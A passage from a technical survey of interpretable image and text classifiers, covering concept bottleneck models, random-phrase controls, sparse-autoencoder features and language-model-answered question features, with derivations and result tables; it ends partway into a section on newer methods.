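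*VLG-CBM* (2024), by Srivastava, Yan and Weng, addresses the problem of location with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around the region matching a free-text phrase. Boxes detected with high confidence become yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer. The builder can also add crops of the boxes to the training images, which makes the concept scores less dependent on backgrounds. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the labels depend on each image's class, so information about the class still leaks into the scores.

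All these accuracy figures are now out of date, and better backbones explain much of the change. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested four backbones with four vision-language models on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An older ResNet-50 backbone with CLIP scored 89.16%. The newer Perception Encoder backbone with SigLIP scored 96.14%, within half a percentage point of a linear probe on the same backbone. On the full ImageNet, *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) reached 86.4% without CLIP.

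The basic design has changed less. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) predicts a broad class such as "dog" and then a narrow one such as "border collie", with separate concepts for each. It uses GPT-4 to propose the concept phrases but keeps the trained projection and the sparse head. A later section covers other recent methods that take their concepts from sparse autoencoders.

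### Why nonsense phrases can work just as well

In a post-hoc CBM, a label-free CBM or LaBo, each concept score is a weighted sum of the entries of z. Write those weights as the rows of a matrix W, with k rows for the phrases and d columns for the entries of z. If the head is also linear, with weights V, the class scores are

Vc = V(Wz) = (VW)z

VW is just another matrix, so the whole model is a linear probe on z.

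The concept layer could still be useful if it limited which probes the model can imitate. Often it doesn't. Let A be the weights of any linear probe, and suppose W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many phrases as dimensions (k ≥ d). Then WᵀW has an inverse, and the builder can choose

V = A(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, which gives VWz = A(WᵀW)⁻¹(WᵀW)z = Az

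The phrases have cancelled out. A large enough set of random phrases almost always has full column rank, so a suitable head can make exactly the same predictions from it as from a carefully chosen list.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose the best probe for some class is 3z₁ + z₂, and two meaningless strings have the scores c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. Then the head 2c₁ + c₂ = 3z₁ + z₂ reproduces the probe.

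If we add a third phrase with the score c₃ = z₁, the head c₁ + 2c₃ also equals 3z₁ + z₂. One version of the model puts its weight on phrases 1 and 2, and the other puts it mostly on phrase 3. Both make the same prediction on every image, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. Whenever there are more phrases than dimensions, infinitely many heads make identical predictions with different weights.

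LaBo requires positive weights, but that alone does not help. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a phrase raises all the class scores equally, so a builder can make any set of weights positive without changing which class scores highest.

The derivation shows what a head can do, but training may not find that head, especially if a penalty keeps most weights at zero. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy on Places365, a dataset of scene images, rose from 43.68% to 48.25%, almost matching the original network's 48.56%. That model had 2,202 phrases for a representation of 2,048 numbers. On ImageNet, the unpenalised model came within about two points of the original network, but in one example from that model, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision.

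### Random words and regenerated lists

Tapli and colleagues tested the argument by replacing relevant phrases with either 2,500 random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", or terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. With either list, a linear CBM still scored above 85% on ImageNet100.

Wang and Paschke used fewer phrases than their representation had dimensions (512), so their heads could not reproduce every possible probe. They took their random phrases from a dictionary, and none of the models had a sparsity penalty.

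| Dataset | Number of phrases | Random phrases | LaBo's phrases | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

The meaningful phrases added 13 points of accuracy on birds, where species differ in details that are unrelated to most dictionary phrases. They added less than three points on the three datasets of everyday objects, where most of the accuracy came from z and almost any set of directions would have preserved it.

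A related problem is that different lists of meaningful concepts can work equally well. Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 generate the ImageNet phrases again and rebuilt the model. Its accuracy was 71.89%, against an average of 71.95% with the original list, which they present as a sign of robustness. But in the two randomly chosen images they show, the explanations changed, with the models using different concepts or giving the same ones different weights. Two images are too few to tell how common this is, but the change is consistent with what the derivation implies for a model with more than 4,000 phrases and 2,048 dimensions, and the sparse head did not prevent it here.

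### Four proposed remedies

One remedy is to limit how many concepts each class can use. *VLG-CBM* measures this by the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero head weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero entries in V) / (number of classes)

Srivastava, Yan and Weng recommend comparing models at the same NEC. Their measure ANEC-5 is accuracy at an NEC of 5, and ANEC-avg is accuracy averaged over several NEC limits. The reasoning is that the head that cancels W usually needs nearly all the phrases, whereas five or ten random directions rarely combine into a useful probe. They also show that even an untrained concept layer can pass on enough information for good predictions if nothing limits the head.

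In Wang and Paschke's tests on CIFAR-10, a stronger sparsity penalty generally lowered the accuracy of a CBM that used random phrases. Their own design limits the phrases by using a decision tree with a small set of them at each branch. It scored 91.6% on CIFAR-10 with relevant phrases and 76.5% with random ones, a much wider gap than in the table above. On TinyImageNet, however, it scored 70.8% with relevant phrases and still reached 64.9% with random ones.

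A cap is also weaker than it looks when the list of phrases is long. Choosing 30 phrases from 4,505 leaves a lot of freedom, and some of those phrases will fit a class by chance. Papers that report NEC should therefore also report the length of the list.

Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear step in the concept encoder. It computes h = ReLU(W₁z), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then c = W₂h. This stops the model from collapsing into a linear probe on z. With an irrelevant concept list, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points, whereas the linear version's accuracy had barely changed.

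Irrelevant phrases still give an accuracy near 60%, on a task where guessing would give 1%. This may be because the class scores are now VW₂h, so with enough phrases the head can cancel W₂ and act as a linear probe on h. The phrases would then matter only by influencing h during training.

The non-linear step also lowered accuracy from 87.96% to 82.27% with relevant phrases. Distillation from a linear probe raised it to 85.56%, but Tapli and colleagues caution that distilled models need further checks for leakage.

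Their third proposal is to judge a list of concepts before training anything. For each image, take the 100 highest concept scores, standardised over the training data, and turn them into proportions that add up to 1. Then compute the entropy:

p_j = exp(c_j) / Σ exp(c_i), H = −Σ p_j log p_j

H is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches log 100 ≈ 4.61 when all 100 score the same. The average of H over images measures how well the list suits the dataset. A second version averages the scores within each class first, because a concept can be present in an image without helping to classify that image.

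The measure worked as intended on ImageNet100 with SAIL, a vision-language model. Relevant phrases had an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 concepts. Roman-law terms scored 4.50, equivalent to about 90 concepts, and random strings scored 4.57. With CLIP, though, the relevant phrases and Roman-law terms scored almost the same, at 4.479 and 4.480. On CUB with CLIP, the order was wrong, as real bird attributes scored 4.456 and Roman-law terms 4.422. These figures do not support Tapli and colleagues' description of the separation as consistent across models.

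The measure was also tested for cleaning up a list in which a quarter of the entries were random words. Of the entries it removed, 17.9% were random words, against 13.7% when entries were removed at random. Random removal should have given about 25%, so the comparison is hard to interpret. For now the measure is useful mainly with SAIL, and anyone using another model should first check that it can recognise an obviously irrelevant list.

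The last remedy replaces lists generated by language models with a general vocabulary. Generated lists can include things that can't be seen in an image, such as "spicy" or "loud". In LaBo, one of the top three phrases for the Barberton daisy was that it is named after the city of Barberton. Sammani and colleagues instead use the 20,000 most common English words for every dataset, after removing class names, their synonyms and their parent categories.

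Their method trains a small network to map an existing classifier's features into the space of a text encoder, using the classifier's own outputs as targets. The weight between a word and a class is the similarity between the word and the class name, so there is no head to train and no chance to fit one to nonsense. If f is the mapped image, the rows of C are the words and the rows of U are the class names, the class scores are

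f CᵀC Uᵀ

Sammani and colleagues point out that if CᵀC were the identity matrix, this would be the original classifier, f Uᵀ. A large set of directions spread evenly through the space makes CᵀC close to a multiple of the identity, whatever the words mean. So their best model's score of 86.4%, against 87.5% for the network they converted, is not evidence that the words matter. A fixed vocabulary does stop a language model from tailoring the list to the classes, and it makes methods easier to compare.

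### How accurate the machine-made labels are

None of these remedies tests whether the "striped breast" score is high for images of striped breasts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine-made labels with reference labels for the same list of concepts in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* In the table, LLaVA is a vision-language model that they asked about each concept in turn. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that the model labels "present".

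| Labels from | Synthetic shapes (precision / recall) | Celebrity faces (precision / recall) | Birds, CUB (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on the simplest images, computer-drawn objects with plain shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that these images differ too much from the training photographs. The high figures on birds may overstate how well the models label individual birds, because CUB labels usually describe the species instead. A labelling method that takes the species into account could match these labels without relying on the details of each photograph. Debole and colleagues also left out larger vision-language models, which might label better but cost more to run.

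Human ratings of the concepts vary just as widely. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase. Averaged over 11 datasets, the annotators thought the phrase applied to only 14% of the images, although the low resolution of some images made the task harder. Oikarinen and colleagues used a less strict test, asking whether their shorter, filtered phrases matched the top ten images as a group. Raters agreed that they did 76.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% for automatically named units in an ordinary network.

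A model can predict well even when its concept labels are bad. On the synthetic shapes, a label-free CBM detected a red pill-shaped object with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but its F1 for the concepts themselves was only 0.57. Anyone judging the model by its predictions would therefore have trusted its explanations far too much.

A small amount of expert labelling repairs much of this. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, used 340 annotated images per dataset, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. They fitted a Gaussian process for each concept, which predicts its value in a new image from the annotated images with the most similar representations. Similarity falls with the distance between representations z and z′:

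K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

Here α and ρ are fitted to the data. The process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so the builder can next ask the expert about the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, with results for CLIP representations in the third column of numbers.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | 340 expert-labelled images | All images labelled |
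|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The expert labels also made the scores better calibrated, so concepts scored at 70% were present closer to 70% of the time. The calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the methods without expert labels. Much of the benefit comes from the labels themselves. With representations from another model, DINO, a linear probe trained on a few expert labels predicted the concepts in faces and skin lesions as well as the Gaussian process did.

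Oikarinen and colleagues advise using human concept labels where they exist for specialised data such as medical images, because CLIP may perform poorly there. For a builder with no labels, a few hundred annotated images seem more useful than a longer list of phrases.

### A control to run

In any pipeline, a builder can measure how much the meaning of the phrases contributes by refitting the model with random phrases. The backbone, number of phrases, training procedure and NEC should stay the same. If the pipeline filters its phrases, it may delete most of the random ones, so the builder has to switch off the filters for both lists or top up the random list to the same length. Random strings and real words from an unrelated field are both worth trying. Each is worth drawing several times, because Tapli and colleagues found that results with irrelevant phrases varied a lot between runs of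 their non-linear model.

Wang and Paschke express the result as a relative gain:

Δ = (accuracy with meaningful phrases − accuracy with random phrases) / accuracy with random phrases

For LaBo's phrases, Δ is 24.7% on CUB and 1.9% on CIFAR-10. Δ should be reported with a linear probe's accuracy, because on CIFAR-10 it could not have exceeded about 6% even if the model had matched the probe. The comparison is also worth repeating at several limits, such as 5, 10 and 30 concepts per class, because a list that beats random phrases at 5 may have no advantage at 30. If random phrases come within a point or two of the list's accuracy at the sparsity the builder intends to use, that accuracy is not evidence for the explanations, and the builder should describe the model as a linear probe.

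## Turning features discovered inside a model into a predictor

A builder who starts from a list of phrases can't be sure that the network detects what the phrases describe. The builder can instead find patterns that recur in the network's representation z, work out what each one responds to, and predict from those. The usual tool for finding these patterns is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites z as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

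### How a sparse autoencoder works

The single entries of z, often called neurons, look like ready-made features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard reason for not using them, which is that one neuron tends to respond to many concepts at once. An SAE replaces the entries of z with M new scores, usually many more than z has entries, and allows only a few of them to be above zero for any one input:

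c = ReLU(W_enc(z − b) + b_enc)

ẑ = b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_M v_M

The first line computes the scores, and the second rebuilds the representation from them. The vectors v₁ to v_M are the dictionary, and training adjusts them along with the encoder's weights to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the scores. Suppose z has two entries, b is zero, and the dictionary contains v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The representation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2v₁ + 1.6v₂ and 2v₃. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2.8λ with two features and 2λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest scores.

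Training needs only a large collection of unlabelled inputs. However, the loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, and Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Discover-then-Name* that sparsity does not guarantee features a person would recognise.

Good reconstruction also makes accuracy a poor test of the features, much as it was for phrases. Take any linear probe A on z. If V is the matrix whose columns are Av₁ to Av_M, then

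Vc + Ab = A(b + c₁v₁ + … + c_M v_M) = Aẑ ≈ Az

A linear head on the SAE scores can therefore nearly match the probe whenever ẑ is close to z, even if no one can name any of the features. This becomes harder only when the number of features is limited.

### From a dictionary to a predictor

The builder first picks a layer and trains the SAE on its representations. Networks split text into word pieces and images into patches, so each feature gets a score for every piece or patch. The builder has to reduce these to one score per input, for example by taking the highest or by using only the score for the last word piece.

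Next come the names. For text, Peng and colleagues describe showing a language model some passages on which a feature scores high and some on which it scores low, and asking what the high ones have in common. With CLIP there is a shortcut, because images and phrases share one space. Rao and colleagues give feature j whichever of 20,000 common English words has the text embedding t closest in direction to v_j:

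name of j = the word with the highest value of (v_j · t) / (‖v_j‖ ‖t‖)

A feature's name can only be as good as the vocabulary it is chosen from. Deleting "bridge" from the vocabulary changed the names of two features for kinds of bridge to "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a well-known bridge of the relevant kind.

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, so the builder has to choose a few. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank them for a yes-or-no task by

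|average of c_j over the "yes" examples − average of c_j over the "no" examples|

and keep the top k. A feature that averages 0.9 on happy tweets and 0.2 on the rest has a gap of 0.7, while one that averages 3 on both has no gap. The rule compares raw scores, so it favours features that happen to have a wide range. The head is then a sparse logistic regression. Choosing features before naming them saves a lot of work.

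The last step is to test the names on examples that weren't used to choose them. A language model reads a feature's name and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts, and the builder correlates the predictions with the real scores. Including examples with middling scores is useful because people name a feature from its strongest examples, but the head uses the feature's score on every input.

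### What the variants add

Rao and colleagues trained one SAE on CLIP's representations of images from a general captioned dataset, named its features, and reused them for four classification tasks. With the larger of two CLIP backbones, their discover-then-name model reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear probe and 75.4% for a label-free CBM. On scene images, the model and the linear probe both reached 55.1%.

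They also tried editing the head to keep only the concepts about birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land, but the test photographs did not follow this pattern. The edit raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%, and on landbirds over water from 71.3% to 86.6%, so the concepts' names were good enough to distinguish bird concepts from background ones.

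A replication, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the original paper's core ideas, but to a lesser extent than that paper presented. Many active features did not match their assigned names. A better naming method produced concepts that people in a user study found more interpretable, but it slightly lowered accuracy. Rao and colleagues' own user study had also found that features whose dictionary vector was far from any word often made no sense to people.

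Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use the SAE only to suggest phrases. A multimodal language model describes the images on which each feature scores highest, turns the descriptions into candidate phrases, and rejects any that are invisible in a picture or concern the background. A greedy search then keeps the phrases whose CLIP embeddings best rebuild the image representations. For each image, the method finds a short weighted sum of those embeddings:

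z = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w_m t_m + ε, with only a few of the w's above or below zero

The method discards the remainder ε and fits a linear head A to the weighted sum of phrase vectors, Σ w_j t_j, so phrase j adds w_j × At_j to the class scores. Its accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo. Accuracy levelled off at about 300 phrases.

Gong and colleagues also compared several methods on the same, smaller CLIP backbone:

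| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| Discover-then-name | 87.6% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| Gong and colleagues | 88.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

The last row almost matches the probe, as expected, because the method selects phrases by how well they help rebuild z. But a phrase can help rebuild z without being true of the picture. For example, the top phrases for one picture of a Tibetan terrier included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

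Non-negative matrix factorisation is an alternative to SAEs for finding features. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) used it to split the table of representations into two non-negative tables, one of concepts and one of their strengths in each image. It then added a gate that removes any concept whose score falls below a learned threshold. On ImageNet, the resulting model scored 79.0%, against 80.9% for the original network, and used about 21 of 3,000 concepts per image. A label-free CBM used more than 4,200 concepts per image, because its sparsity penalty limits the number of concepts for each class, and different classes use different concepts.

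Discovery can also miss a concept the builder wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on ImageNet images. They used two lists of ImageNet-related phrases, and 27% of the phrases in one list and 45% in the other had no feature of their own. They also measured how well each feature matched a phrase, and whether setting the feature to a high value made a vision-language model name that phrase when shown a blank white image. Only 19% of features were above average on both measures.

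The 19% is low partly because the cut-offs are averages. About 39% of features were above average on the first measure and 44% on the second, so if the measures were unrelated, 17% would have been above average on both. The result mainly shows that features that are easy to name are hardly more likely than others to control the output.

Kulkarni and colleagues delete more than half the features and add new ones, which they train to imitate CLIP's scores for the missing phrases. The average match with a phrase rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and the average steering score from 0.198 to 0.261. The old features that survived the deletion scored 0.238 and 0.263 on their own, so nearly all of the gain came from deleting weak features. The new features let users ask for the concepts they need. The study tested steering instead of classification, so its scores don't measure how well a head trained on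 these features would predict.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, concentrate on keeping the list short. They train a black-box "teacher" on the representation and add SAE features one at a time to explain its outputs. In each round, a least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the features chosen so far, and R is what the fit leaves unexplained. The method looks at the inputs with the largest leftovers and finds the patches or words that the teacher relies on and the current features miss. Features active there form a shortlist, and the winner has the highest

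s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists feature j's scores on all the inputs. Suppose R is (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) on four inputs. A feature that scores 1 on the first and third inputs and 0 elsewhere gets 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06. One that scores 1 on all four gets 0, because it can't separate the inputs that the fit overrates from those it underrates.

The final head learns from the true labels. In each training step it receives only the first k features discovered, with k chosen at random, so it can predict from any number of them. It was more than 90% confident after two features for a photograph of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

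Averaged over six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 features and scored 0.4 percentage points below its teacher. With randomly chosen features, it needed 231 and scored 2.1 points below. The method also worked on text. When sorting news stories by topic, it scored 90.4% with 94 features, the same as a head on 31,477 features. When labelling the role of sentences in medical abstracts, it scored 76.0% with 100 features, compared with 73.6% for a head on 25,893 features.

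The predictor depends heavily on its teacher. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the trained teacher for medical abstracts with a language model not trained on the task, the new teacher scored about 28%, AnyBottle 44%, and a head on all the SAE features 71%. A teacher that relies on a shortcut will also pass it on to the predictor, although a person is more likely to spot it among 100 features than among 25,000.

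### The Alzheimer's classifier

In all these models, a neural network still computes the scores. Goodfire's Alzheimer's study used SAE features to choose what to measure, then built a classifier that runs without the features or the network.

The company Prima Mente built an Alzheimer's classifier on Pleiades, its model with seven billion parameters. For this classifier, Pleiades reads fragments of DNA circulating in a patient's blood, along with their methylation, a chemical marking that affects which genes are active. The classifier merges the representations of the fragments within each region of the genome, then merges the results into one representation for the patient.

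Goodfire first used probes to recover methylation and fragment length from the representations. This showed that both were available to the classifier, but not whether it used them. To find out, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's output, which led them to the nine features that track fragment length.

They then looked at how Pleiades represents the length of DNA fragments. Projected into three dimensions, the representations form a U-shaped curve, with short fragments at one end and long ones at the other. The curvature reaches an extreme near 167 base pairs, the length of the DNA wound around a single protein spool plus a short linker. (Goodfire calls this a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.) Points like this, along with research on cancer, guided the choice of size ranges to measure.

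The 2,478 candidate measurements were seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of fragments in a given size range, for each of 354 regions. To reduce differences between laboratory batches, the researchers replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. They then drew 100 random resamples of the 81 training patients, ran the selection procedure on each, and kept the 11 measurements chosen in at least 90 resamples. This guards against measurements that depend on a few unusual patients, but one that works in the whole group only by coincidence could still be selected, because every resample comes from the same 81 people.

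The 25 people in the independent cohort provide the real test:

| Measurements in the logistic regression | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

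With so few people, the rise from 0.78 to 0.84 could easily be chance. Goodfire also ran the final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. This suggests the classifier doesn't detect brain disease in general. But the result doesn't rule out an artefact in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected, because such an artefact would probably be absent from a different dataset.

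The 11 inputs are direct measurements, so nobody has to check whether a feature's name describes it accurately. Any laboratory can measure the "share of fragments below a certain length in this region", for example. But the regression ignores anything else Pleiades may have learned.

Goodfire calls this step distillation, but it chose measurements that separate patients from healthy people, not ones that reproduce Pleiades' outputs. It doesn't report how often the regression's predictions match Pleiades', or how Pleiades scored on the 25 people. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes Pleiades' detection of Alzheimer's as highly accurate, but without a score on the same people, one can't tell how much accuracy was lost by using the simpler regression. The regression tests a hypothesis about the disease that came from looking inside Pleiades, and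 isn't evidence of how Pleiades reaches its answers.

### Whether the features improve prediction

If SAE features are the concepts a network uses, a classifier built on them should have an advantage when data are scarce or noisy, because it has fewer and more relevant quantities to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They compared classifiers built on 16 or 128 SAE features with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and boosted decision trees, applied directly to the language model's representation.

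The researchers imagined someone who picks one method per task on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE heads to the choices improved that person's test results. This avoids overstating the performance of SAEs by trying many and reporting the best test score. With plenty of balanced data, the person would have picked an SAE head for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With as few as two training examples, or with only 5% of examples in one class, adding SAE heads gave no average improvement. SAE heads also did not beat logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong.

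They also tested eight tasks on altered text, for example by changing its language, and the SAE heads often did worse than logistic regression. The feature descriptions helped to repair some of the heads. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, with "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature about scientific equipment last. Using only the top feature raised the AUROC on the altered text by 0.024. The same step raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task needed all eight features.

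In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. On prompts unlike those in training, SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December the team was moving towards methods it could test on concrete tasks in current models.

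Better SAEs may not change this. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as the 113-task study, cautions that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Peng and colleagues also point out that the SAE computes its scores from z, so the scores cannot contain more information about the answer than z does. At best, they make that information easier to use.

These results show that SAE features don't improve accuracy, but someone who wants a readable predictor mainly needs them to lose little of it. AnyBottle was within 0.2 points of a trained teacher on both text datasets, which suggests that a hundred well-chosen features can be enough.

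Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern concepts specified in advance. To detect whether a text mentions dogs, a builder can collect examples and train a probe, but this doesn't work for finding out which concepts make people click on a headline, because there is no known concept to train the probe on. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts to test against the clicks. The Alzheimer's study fits the second case, because the researchers had expected methylation to dominate and would not have started with fragment length.

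The distinction explains why both kinds of result can be true, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. That would take a comparison with other ways of generating candidates, such as the factorisation that Schrodi and colleagues used or asking a language model for ideas. A dictionary can also lack a concept, so failing to find a signal in it is weak evidence that the network doesn't use that signal.

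### Dictionaries that change between runs

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting points can produce noticeably different dictionaries. A concept may have its own feature in one run, be spread over several in the next, and be missing from a third. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this problem by Paulo and Belrose, who studied random starts, and by Leask and colleagues, who found that SAEs do not settle on a single set of basic units.

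If a predictor uses the features directly, its explanations depend partly on the random seed used to train the dictionary. Two builders could follow the same procedure and give a loan applicant different explanations. A builder can check for this by training several dictionaries with different seeds and seeing whether the head's most important concepts recur. Instability does less harm when the features only suggest what to measure. Another run might have split fragment length into seven features instead of nine, but the measurements would have been the same.

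*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more basic reason to doubt SAE features. In artificial data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the representations but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real networks, SAEs with either the dictionary directions or the pattern of active features fixed at random matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability. As with phrases, a builder can run a control by refitting the head on a partly random dictionary of equal size and measuring how far accuracy and the naming scores fall.

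Stępień and colleagues address the instability by using class labels while training the dictionary. Each feature can be associated with only a limited number of classes, and training rewards the SAE when the features active on an image are associated with that image's class. The trained SAE can then classify images without a separate head. However, this training also adds class information to the features, so a feature that looks like "pointed ears" may partly mean "Siamese cat". This makes leakage more likely, so the feature names need closer checking than those of an ordinary SAE.

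Using neurons instead would avoid the problem, since a trained network has only one set of them. The evidence comparing neurons with SAE features is mixed. In Rao and colleagues' user study, people found SAE features much more consistent in meaning than the entries of CLIP's image representation. But Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated geographic facts better than SAE features did. A sparse head on raw neurons takes minutes to fit, and an SAE isn't worth the extra complexity unless it improves on that head in accuracy or in naming tests.

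## Having a language model define and score the features

Sparse autoencoder features are numbers that someone has to name afterward. For text, medical records and tables, a builder can instead write each feature as a question, such as "Does the customer complain about the price?", and have a language model answer it for every case. These features are readable from the start, although the model may still answer the questions wrongly.

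In a typical procedure, a language model reads a description of the task and some labelled examples, then proposes a list of yes-or-no questions. The same model or a cheaper one answers every question for every case, which gives a table of ones and zeros. An ordinary program fits a logistic regression or a small decision tree to the table. The builder then shows the language model some cases that the predictor got wrong, asks for better questions, and repeats the cycle.

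Suppose a company wants to predict from emails which customers will cancel. A language model reads each email and answers whether it mentions a competitor and whether it complains about the price. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. With invented weights, the head computes the log-odds of cancelling as −1 + 1.5(mentions a competitor) + 0.8(complains about the price). An email that does both has log-odds of 1.3, a probability of about 0.79. Anyone can check the two answers against the email, but the language model that produced them is still a black box.

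### From expert questions to automatic search

In an early version, the expert wrote the questions. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, had a radiologist write 105 of them for chest X-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" The open language model Flan-T5 answered them, and logistic regressions used the answers to predict 12 findings. The features were probabilities instead of plain answers:

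c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Rounding the scores to yes or no lowered the average AUROC by 0.06. McInerney and colleagues conclude that giving the head the model's confidence helps, but some of the gain may come from leakage.

The readable models did worse than both a fine-tuned network and a logistic regression on 30,000 word features, but they made errors easier to investigate. For one report, the model predicted fluid in the lungs (edema), contrary to the reference label. A radiologist looked at the features behind the prediction, reread the report, and concluded that the label was wrong.

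Text bottleneck models use the language model itself to search for concepts. As *ClinStructor* (2025) describes them, each round fits the predictor to the full dataset, then extracts new concepts from the examples with the highest loss. This takes so many language model calls that the original evaluation used only about 250 examples per dataset. *ClinStructor* avoids the repeated rounds by extracting all its features in one step.

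Several sets of questions may fit the data about equally well. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) treats this as uncertainty about the concepts, using Bayes' rule:

P(questions | data) ∝ P(data | questions) × P(questions)

The language model suggests candidate questions and supplies the prior, P(questions), from its background knowledge. A Bayesian search can give weight to several sets of questions instead of presenting one as the only explanation.

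Related work uses the answers as a general representation of a text. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) makes one language model call per question for each text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes a later method, CQG-MBQA, which clusters texts by meaning and has a language model write questions that distinguish the clusters. The differences these questions capture may have little to do with the outcome a builder wants to predict.

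### What the newer searches show the language model

The methods published in autumn 2026 differ mostly in what the language model sees before it proposes a feature.

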